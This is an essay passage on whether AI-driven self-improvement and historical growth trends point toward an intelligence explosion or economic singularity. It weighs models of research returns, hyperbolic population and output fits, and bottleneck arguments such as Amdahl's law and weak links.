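Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, while the thesis has to hold over a long series of improvements. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and his success might be evidence that he had an enormous gift for design. It is also not obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

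Thorstad seems right that one case cannot establish a rule about dozens of generations. Without the Turing example, Chalmers has little support for the proportionality thesis beyond its plausibility. His fallback is that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

Thorstad's broader evidence is more open to dispute. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so linear gains in them don't imply slow progress. The evidence shows that performance grows more slowly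 than computing power on the usual scales, but doesn't establish whether the ability to improve AI does too.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Thorstad reports it, Bostrom treats the rate at which intelligence grows as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that the sources of easy improvement Bostrom cites, such as larger training datasets, may help at first and then run out.

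### The condition for a runaway

As AI improves, it supplies more research effort, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. Recent work often summarizes the balance between these two effects with one number, r, which is how many times performance doubles each time total research effort doubles.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Let S be the total research effort so far and A the performance of the AI software, measured by how much research it can do on those computers.

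1. By the definition of r, doubling S multiplies A by 2^r, so A is proportional to S^r.
2. The machines do all the research, so the effort they add each year is proportional to A. This gives dS/dt = c · S^r, where c is a constant.
3. Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate of total effort, c · S^(r−1).

Because total effort always rises, the growth rate also rises if r is above 1, and progress speeds up. The growth rate stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same split in terms of increasing and decreasing returns.

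Suppose, for example, that researchers have done 100 years of work so far and that the machines now do another 100 years' worth each year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the machines improve only when the total work has doubled.

| Total effort, in years of work | Time taken if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 200 to 400 | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
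| 400 to 800 | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 800 to 1,600 | 34 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |

When r is 2, the first 100 years of additional work make the machines four times as productive. The next fourfold gain takes twice as much work, but the machines finish it in half the time. Progress therefore speeds up even though improvements are getting harder to find. Falling research productivity stops the loop only if it falls faster than the machines improve.

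At one doubling every two years, chip performance doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while annual effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. If total effort grew in step with annual effort, r was about 5. Hanson had been puzzled that a growing workforce did not shorten the doubling time. It did not because effort grew steadily, doubling about once a decade, and steady growth in effort gives steady growth in performance. In the automated loop, by contrast, the workforce's growth would depend on the results of its own work.

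With an r of 5, Yudkowsky's series becomes 24 months, 14 months, 8 months and so on, and reaches its limit after about four years and eight months instead of four years. The growing difficulty of chip design, taken alone, barely changes his answer. But this calculation is about ideas, and much of the eighteen-fold increase in effort was equipment and money, which a fast mind cannot supply by thinking.

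An r above 1 is also far from enough to support the one-day claim. If x is performance in the earlier rule dx/dt = a · x^(1+e), then e equals 1 − 1/r. If performance takes a year to double at first, it has to grow by a factor of 365^(r/(r−1)) before it doubles in a day. That factor is about 1,600 when r is 5 and about 133,000 when r is 2. When r is 1.2, it is roughly 2 × 10^15, and it is hard to believe that better software could improve performance that much on the same computers.

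Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. The newsletter Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human. If the machines in the table began fifty times as productive, every entry would shrink by a factor of fifty. In the column where r is 0.5, the machines would quadruple their performance in under two months, even though each stage would take longer than the last.

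### Estimates of the loop's strength

Attempts to measure the loop have put AI on both sides of the threshold, partly because they measure somewhat different things.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cheryl Wu (2026) treats AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Wu shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If AI that is 1% better raised research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output made AI 1.5% better, the product would be 0.75, and each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Wu's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

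Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop is roughly a tenth to a fifth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) models how AI could speed up research while computing power and human labour stay fixed. AI can become capable of more of the research tasks, or it can do more work per unit of computing on tasks it already performs. Tadepalli finds that the acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other. Capability probably improves fast enough, but efficiency is so close to the threshold that it could fall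 on either side. When he ran the model many times with parameters drawn at random from their plausible ranges, the acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of the runs.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas lean the other way. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Using an economic model of the loop, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it does not show that r is below 1, since ideas were getting harder to find in semiconductors too.

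Some of these results are compatible, because a loop can be too weak today and still cross the threshold as machines take over more tasks. Wu's calculation describes the loops at their present strength, while people still do part of the work. Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would be enough if they continue.

The choice of what to count as research effort matters at least as much. Suppose that software became eight times as efficient (three doublings) while the number of researchers rose fourfold (two doublings) and the computing power for their experiments rose sixteenfold (four doublings). Counting researchers gives an r of 1.5, which would imply a runaway, while counting computing power gives 0.75, which would imply a fade. The second result is the bigger problem for those who expect the loop to work, because with a fixed stock of computers, a growing number of automated researchers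 would have to compete for the computing power to run experiments.

Observed speed-ups cannot yet settle the question. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a single doubling of the pace could be the kind of one-time gain that Hanson described. Better data on efficiency would help most. Tadepalli attributes 45% of the uncertainty in his result to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to all his other parameters combined. AI companies hold much of the relevant data, and Wu has listed measurements that they could make and feasibly publish.

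## Whether past growth has been heading for a vertical line

Measurements of the AI feedback loop go back a few years at most, but estimates of human population and output go back many thousands. Several researchers have found that those estimates fit a curve with a vertical asymptote. If they are right, the runaway progress that Vinge expected from superhuman machines would be the final part of an acceleration that began long before computers.

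### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* on the growth of world population. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food. The three argued that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola:

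N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The typical error was about 7%, and the curve becomes infinite late in 2026. That date was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so the calculation could not single out a day. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains the choice of 13 November as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The three did not expect an infinite population, but used the absurd result to argue for families of little more than two children.

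World population on the day was about 8.3 billion. The table compares the curve with the actual figures, in billions.

| Start of year | On the 1960 curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the forecast looked accurate. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population diverged from the forecast around 1993, but Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still finds population ahead of the forecast in 1994.

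The growth rate departed from the curve much earlier than population did. It peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year, according to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), a Ukrainian report that the world did not end on 13 November 2026. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have reached 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. The real rate in the 1980s was 1.8%. Population stayed above the curve for so long only because it was already well above it when growth slowed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence to the 1960s, within a few years of the original paper's publication.

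Population stopped following the curve because the global birth rate fell. The rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, and population growth had dropped below 1% a year by 2020. People chose smaller families well before they ran out of food or room, so the curve's failure is weak evidence about physical limits.

Yakovenko has refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 fits well from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, the data fit a much slower curve that reaches infinity in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This undermines the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, because on Yakovenko's fit, even someone with good figures in 1700 would have been wrong by eleven centuries.

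Yakovenko's replacement curve for world population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the population seems to have passed that level already.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper attributed faster growth to cooperation but did not explain how cooperation sped it up. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) supplied a mechanism. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

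Kremer combines this with Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A · p^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then A · p^(α−1). If that stays at subsistence, any improvement in A must show up as more people, and population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Technology itself grows at the rate g · p, where g is how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

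growth rate of population = g · p / (1 − α)

Double the population and its growth rate doubles too, which makes the curve a hyperbola.

To test this, Kremer assembled population estimates for 37 periods since one million BC and compared growth rates with population. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. With that slope and the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, the equation gives an infinite population in about 2026. Kremer did not expect this to happen, since in a fuller version of the model population lags behind technology and incomes rise slowly. Richer parents then eventually have fewer children.

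The close fit is weaker evidence about the distant past than it appears. Kremer repeats the test with three rival sets of estimates, including one by the ecologist Edward Deevey, and gets a slope of 0.52 from Deevey's figures as well. But Deevey's estimate for 4000 BC is 86.5 million people, compared with 7 million in Kremer's main source. On Deevey's figures, population grew sixteenfold in the four thousand years before that date and by only about half in the four thousand years after it. If two such different prehistories give the same slope, the slope must depend mostly on data from the last few centuries.

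Kremer replies that the upward trend also appears in the older data. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from then to 1600. The trend does hold over very long periods, but it can reverse over shorter ones. In Kremer's own table, population grew by about 0.12% a year in the last millennium BC but by only 0.04% in the first millennium AD, when there were more people to invent things. Kremer treats collapses, plagues and invasions as shocks that average out, and they may, but a thousand years is a long time for them not to have done so.

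His other test avoids this difficulty by comparing places. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off.

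Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would rank in this order by chance only once in 24 times. These odds assume that large regions have no other advantage, but a bigger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking however many inventors there were. The model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When Kremer sets it to match population density in the Old World, it gives the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, against an estimated 0.36. The comparison is decent evidence that population matters for technology, but much weaker evidence that growth followed a hyperbola.

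### Growth in jumps

Hanson, who had pressed Vinge for numbers in 1998, was by then working on a different description of the same history. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides the growth of world product, the value of everything people produce, into periods, each with its own constant doubling time. The figures here are from a revision of May 2000.

| Period | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of world product |
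|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The late date for industry comes from how Hanson joins the periods. He uses one formula, in which a new way of growing can take over suddenly or gradually. In the best fit, the change to farming is sharp and the change to industry is very slow.

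The economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson takes a third ratio from the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunters' economy. If the next period brings a similar speed-up, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls the agreement between these estimates remarkably precise, but it rests on only three ratios, one of which compares economic growth with growth in brain size. The December 2000 version, Hanson (2000), refers to a doubling time in days.

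The timing of the jump is less clear. If the industrial period lasts for as many doublings as earlier periods did, the next period starts in about 2067 or 2075 by one method of counting, but should have begun in 1976 or 1996 by another. Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. This version predicted 22-fold growth for the twentieth century, below the actual 37-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry too late.

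A more serious problem is that growth has since moved away from the rate the model projects. The doubling time of 6.3 years is a projection of where the industrial economy is heading, not an observed figure, and the model puts the halfway point in 2020. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but it took 19 years to double after 2000. Starting from 19 years, the same ratios give a doubling time of four to seven weeks for the next era of growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson allows that it could be a month and concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

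None of these speeds would make one day equal all earlier history. With a doubling time of two weeks, each day adds about 5% to everything before it. Only a second jump of the same size, to a doubling time of one to three hours, would be enough.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman's model, the source of the 0.55 exponent for world output, returns to a single curve but lets chance push output off course at every moment. If an epidemic delays an invention by a century, everything that would have followed from it is delayed too. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures instead of one line. The method appealed to Roodman because it might soften the paradox by making infinity possible but not certain.

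In Roodman's model, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047, and the probability that it never would was about 10^−69. That probability is conditional on the equation being right and is not evidence that it is. Roodman accepts that infinite output conflicts with physics, and concludes more loosely that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse because growth uses up something essential. In either case, he argues, the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

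Standard models of economic growth assume that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate. Roodman instead lets output feed back into all the inputs and shows that steady growth then almost never happens. The inputs either decline or accelerate together. On this view, acceleration is easy to explain, but the steady 1.7% annual growth in US income per person since 1820 is a puzzle.

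Still, the curve describes recent growth poorly. Without the shocks, a hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 implies output growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Actual growth averaged less than 4% a year from 2000 to 2019.

Other fits give different dates. Johansen and Sornette get 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic figures. The best hyperbola Hanson found became infinite in 2004. The data constrain the date only loosely. Yakovenko points out that Johansen and Sornette tried asymptotes in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got a similar curve each time, with slightly different exponents.

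### Kurzweil's milestones

Ray Kurzweil's best-known charts measure the time between turning points in the history of life and technology, rather than people or money. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 15 lists of these events, from sources including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps ranging from billions of years down to a few years.

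Such a line is easy to produce by accident. Suppose someone remembers one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfect line towards the present on Kurzweil's scales. A Roman who remembered events at the same intervals would have drawn the same line towards his own time.

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, which is his most quoted figure. He assumed that the pace doubles every ten years. If each decade is counted at its final pace, the ten decades are worth 20, 40, 80 years and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the pace instead rises smoothly within each decade, the total is closer to 15,000.

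This is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of a decade, so no day ever matches all the days before it. By 2100, a day would hold nearly three years of progress at the pace of 2000. If the pace rises smoothly, everything achieved before 2000 is worth only about 14 years at the 2000 pace. A single day in the 2120s would therefore match all history up to 2000, though nowhere near all history up to the 2120s. Kurzweil believed that the doubling time was itself shrinking, which would bring that day forward, but the 20,000-year figure doesn't rely on that belief. The figure does require a measure of progress, and nobody has defined one well enough to check whether it doubles.

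Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with logistic curves, had collected much of the milestone data that Kurzweil used and became one of his sharpest critics. Like Sandberg, Modis objects that people choose milestones subjectively and favour recent ones, whose effects they are still living with. A list that gives farming one entry but counts the personal computer and the internet separately makes progress appear to accelerate. Kurzweil responded by using many lists. This helps offset biases that differ between compilers, but not the view of the past they shared from living in the same period.

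Modis also objects that natural growth processes do not stay exponential. In a 2002 paper on the growth of complexity, he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to thirteen lists of milestones and preferred the logistic one. On that curve, the rate of change has already peaked and will now fall. He inferred from this that the universe is about halfway through its life.

The criticism of the lists is stronger than the forecast Modis made from them, and the milestones are not good evidence for either man's curve. If recent events are over-represented, a logistic curve fitted to the same events has the same error, and its turning point falls suspiciously close to when Modis was writing. The first half of a logistic curve also looks much like an exponential, so data that end at the supposed midpoint can hardly show that a slowdown is coming.

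### How much the old figures can bear

The long historical series for population and output are less independent than they look, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. No one recorded world output in 5000 BC. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*, took population figures from Kremer and, in one version, estimated income per person from the rate of population growth. Hanson reports that the rule for doing so came from data for roughly 1850 to 1950. For most of history, then, that version's output figures are derived from population figures. Kremer's population figures after 10,000 BC come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates are the usual alternative,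 also relied heavily on that atlas for everything before 1500.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and concluded that there is less reason to expect a future explosion in growth than people might suppose. His main doubt is about the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, for which the data are too poor to show whether growth was already speeding up. If it was not, the hyperbola's shape comes from one sudden rise, and the smooth acceleration before it is an artefact of drawing a curve through uncertain estimates. He thinks growth in earlier eras was most likely erratic, with a rough upper limit.

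In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested whether the growth rate rises in strict proportion to output, although any exponent above zero, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55, sends output to infinity in finite time. He also criticized most people in this debate, Hanson included, for saying that a curve fits "well" without an explicit account of the errors, so nobody can say what would count against it. Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for his best hyperbola, but it had eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has two or three.

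Roodman is right about the exponent, but he partly conceded the point about jumps. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one in ten chance that the economy would be as large in 1820 as it actually was. He now finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that all of them are in the past.

The data are bad, but they do show that growth has accelerated enormously since prehistory. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds growth rates that range over five orders of magnitude, and no plausible error in the old figures could turn that into a constant rate. The figures are much too imprecise, though, to show that growth accelerated along one smooth line towards the early twenty-first century.

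The acceleration has not continued in the leading economies either. Population growth in the United States has fallen from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person has grown at a steady rate, so total output now grows more slowly than it did then. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that across many countries and periods, total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. This is linear growth, which in the long run is slower than exponential growth, let alone hyperbolic growth. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the size of the yearly gain jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930, though these jumps were much gentler than Hanson's.

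Kremer's model suggests why the acceleration stopped. In the model, more people produced more ideas, which led to more food, which supported more people. The last step failed when richer parents began to have fewer children. The essay *1960*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, is subtitled "The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled". Machines that could do the work of inventors would restore the loop, since an economy can turn extra output into more computers regardless of how many children people have. The old growth curve cannot show whether that will happen, because it only describes the period when the loop was working.

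### What each reading implies

If growth followed a smooth hyperbola, people would have plenty of warning before it reached infinity. With Roodman's exponent, the next doubling always takes about a third of the time left, so an economy that doubles in ten years is 32 years from infinity and one that doubles in a year is about three years from it. The world economy now doubles in about 20 years. If it joined such a curve today, infinity would be more than 60 years off, and people would see growth speed up for decades before a single day made much difference. Growth does not appear to be speeding up now. Anyone who still believes in the hyperbola has to regard the past two centuries of steady growth at the frontier as a temporary deviation, a possibility Roodman thinks is hard to rule out completely.

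If growth comes in jumps, people should expect to see steady growth until the next one, so the recent record is not evidence that another jump is impossible or that one is due. Hanson sketches a jump that begins in 2041, when the growth rate rises by about a twentieth of its usual value, a change few economists would notice. In his scenario, six years later the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

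Early signs of such a jump would be hard to see in total output. Hanson expects a new way of growing to exist for some time as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. A commenter on Garfinkel's post gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the whole, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten.

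## What could slow the curve or flatten it

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He had power failures and envious neighbours in mind, but the remark is also true of the equations. Take the economy whose first doubling lasts 23 years, whose second lasts 11.5, and which becomes infinite after 46. If it starts at size 1 and time is in years, it grows at the rate x²/46. A brake changes this to

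dx/dt = (x²/46) · (1 − x/L)

where L is a ceiling that hardly affects growth while x is small. The economy still doubles within a single day at some point if L is more than about 48,500 times the starting size. With a lower ceiling, even the fastest doubling takes longer than a day.

Few people in this debate deny that some brake exists. They disagree about how far up the curve it starts to matter.

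### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides much of the evidence that research gets harder, including the eighteen-fold figure for semiconductors. The economists took measurable quantities, such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre, and divided each one's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so a laboratory that buys an expensive machine counts as having hired more people.

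Research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year for chips, and also fell for crops, medicine and individual companies. Across the US economy, it fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s on, halving about every 13 years.

Chips are one of the milder cases of diminishing returns to research. Their r, the measure of those returns, was about 5, but the paper's estimates imply an r of only about 0.3 for the productivity of the whole economy.

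Other economists dispute the interpretation. If productivity naturally grows by a constant amount each year, as Philippon argues, its percentage growth falls even when researchers are as useful as ever. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort and colleagues, follows the patents of US firms over 46 years and finds that patents per researcher rose. This is only modest evidence against a decline in research productivity, since a patent can protect something trivial. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu attribute part of the decline to the growth of the profession, which has to take in less gifted people as it expands.

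Chips have taken more and more effort to improve, and their progress is now slowing too. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) uses a new database of processors to show that Moore's law was slowing by 2025. Koomey still expects gains from better software and smaller switches, but thinks companies will have to change their organisation and business models to get them.

AI can work against these limits by multiplying the number of researchers. The human research workforce took decades to grow, while a company can make as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can run. Copying also avoids the problem that Ekerdt and Wu describe, since the millionth copy is as able as the first.

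With a fixed stock of computers, the feedback loop speeds up only if r is above 1. The threshold is much lower if machines can also build more machines. Doubling their number then doubles both output and research, and the research makes every machine more productive. In theory, any r above 0 leads to a vertical asymptote. If output also depends on something that cannot grow, such as land, r has to exceed that input's share of income. The economy-wide r of 0.3 would still be enough if fixed inputs earned a tenth of all income. The rising difficulty of research therefore slows progress only a little once machines can do everything, including building more machines, but it slows progress much more while some of the work still needs people.

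### Work that stays at human speed

In the 1998 debate, the philosopher Max More argued mainly that a superfast mind would still have to wait. It would need money, it would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would have to work with companies and people who moved at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around them. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which millions of such minds working together would bring swift improvements without a sudden break.

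Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit, known as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Suppose that 1% of the work stays at human speed. Machines that do the rest 100 times faster speed up the whole only 50-fold. Machines a million times faster bring it to just under 100-fold, and no machine can do better than that.

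| Share of work at human speed | Largest possible speed-up | Shortest doubling time for an economy that now takes 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 years |
| 1% | 100 | 84 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.4 days |
| 0.012% | About 8,400 | 1 day |

For the economy to double in a day, the slow steps could take no more than about one hour in each year of the original work. A single clinical trial or planning dispute would exceed that limit. But the formula holds only if the slow steps come one after another and nobody finds a way round them. A laboratory can run a thousand experiments at once, and a good enough simulation can replace some of them.

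Economists get a similar ceiling from what they call weak links, which are tasks that the economy needs and cannot easily replace with others. In the 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, whatever is essential and hard to improve can hold back growth, however good machines become at the rest. Suppose machines supply unlimited amounts of tasks that used to make up a share m of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of

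(1/(1 − m))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is 0.5, this is Amdahl's law again. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would make Americans only about 2% richer, an example Charles Jones uses in his talks. Unlimited supplies of 99% of all tasks would make them 100 times richer.

The result is very sensitive to σ. With 99% of tasks automated, the ceiling is less than fivefold when σ is 0.25 and a millionfold when σ is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) also treats the ease of replacing ordinary inputs with information as the key question, and his tests suggested that no singularity was near. But they used data from an economy in which people did most of the work, and σ could be different for tasks that no one has yet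 automated.

Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still decides which ones to invert. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. Jones thinks annual growth could then exceed 5%, according to a Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). The same weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because an attacker only has to break one of them.

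A large fall in the price of AI may not bring an equally large rise in output. Eurasia Review's *Moore’s Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer* reports that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. In a study of 5,172 customer support agents, AI help raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%.

### Whether the bottlenecks will last

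One reply is that machines can take over the bottlenecks too. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI workers would restore the loop between output and ideas that falling birth rates broke. By "explosive" they mean roughly ten times the present growth rate. They consider nine objections, including production bottlenecks, and judge that most are unlikely to be decisive. They stop short of high confidence, partly because they do not know how governments would react or how tight the physical bottlenecks are.

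Bottlenecks also attract effort, because as other tasks become cheap, the remaining ones take up most of spending and the reward for automating them rises. The weak-links models already include this effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of task, and that the main benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. They estimate that automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The key assumption, given in their slides, also titled *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), is that newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labour costs.

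The dispute is mostly about how long this takes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's projections that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that people might detect a growth explosion some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, everything improves as quickly as computer chips did, and growth is 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30% or more by then, because its author expects automation much sooner.

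Some weak links may last because people want them to. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as a ballerina's performance. Machines cannot take over that work without destroying part of what customers pay for. This sector could limit measured output, but it would hardly slow the design of better computers.

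In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth if machines replace labour. In the simplest version, where machines do all the work, the growth rate is s·A − δ, and nothing in standard theory keeps it in single digits. In this formula, s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is yearly output per unit of machinery, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year.

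Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but doubt that real economies will meet the conditions. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Firms would need buyers and a reason to invest, cyberattacks would have to stay rare enough not to destroy the gains, and AI would also have to speed up research. They think growth of 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

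In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, growth reaches 15% by 2030 only in an extreme scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. By contrast, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, quoted by Moll and Imas, advises people to prepare for an economy that doubles within a year.

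| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 14 to 18 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% | 5 years |
| Bayesian Investor | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Sholto Douglas | 100% | 1 year |

Even the most extreme of these figures leaves the economy growing 365 times too slowly for one day to match all earlier history. To grow fast enough, an economy run entirely by machines would need each machine to produce new machinery worth as much as itself in about a day and a half, even if everything was reinvested and nothing wore out. Bacteria can copy themselves in twenty minutes, so that speed is physically possible, but no factory comes close to it.

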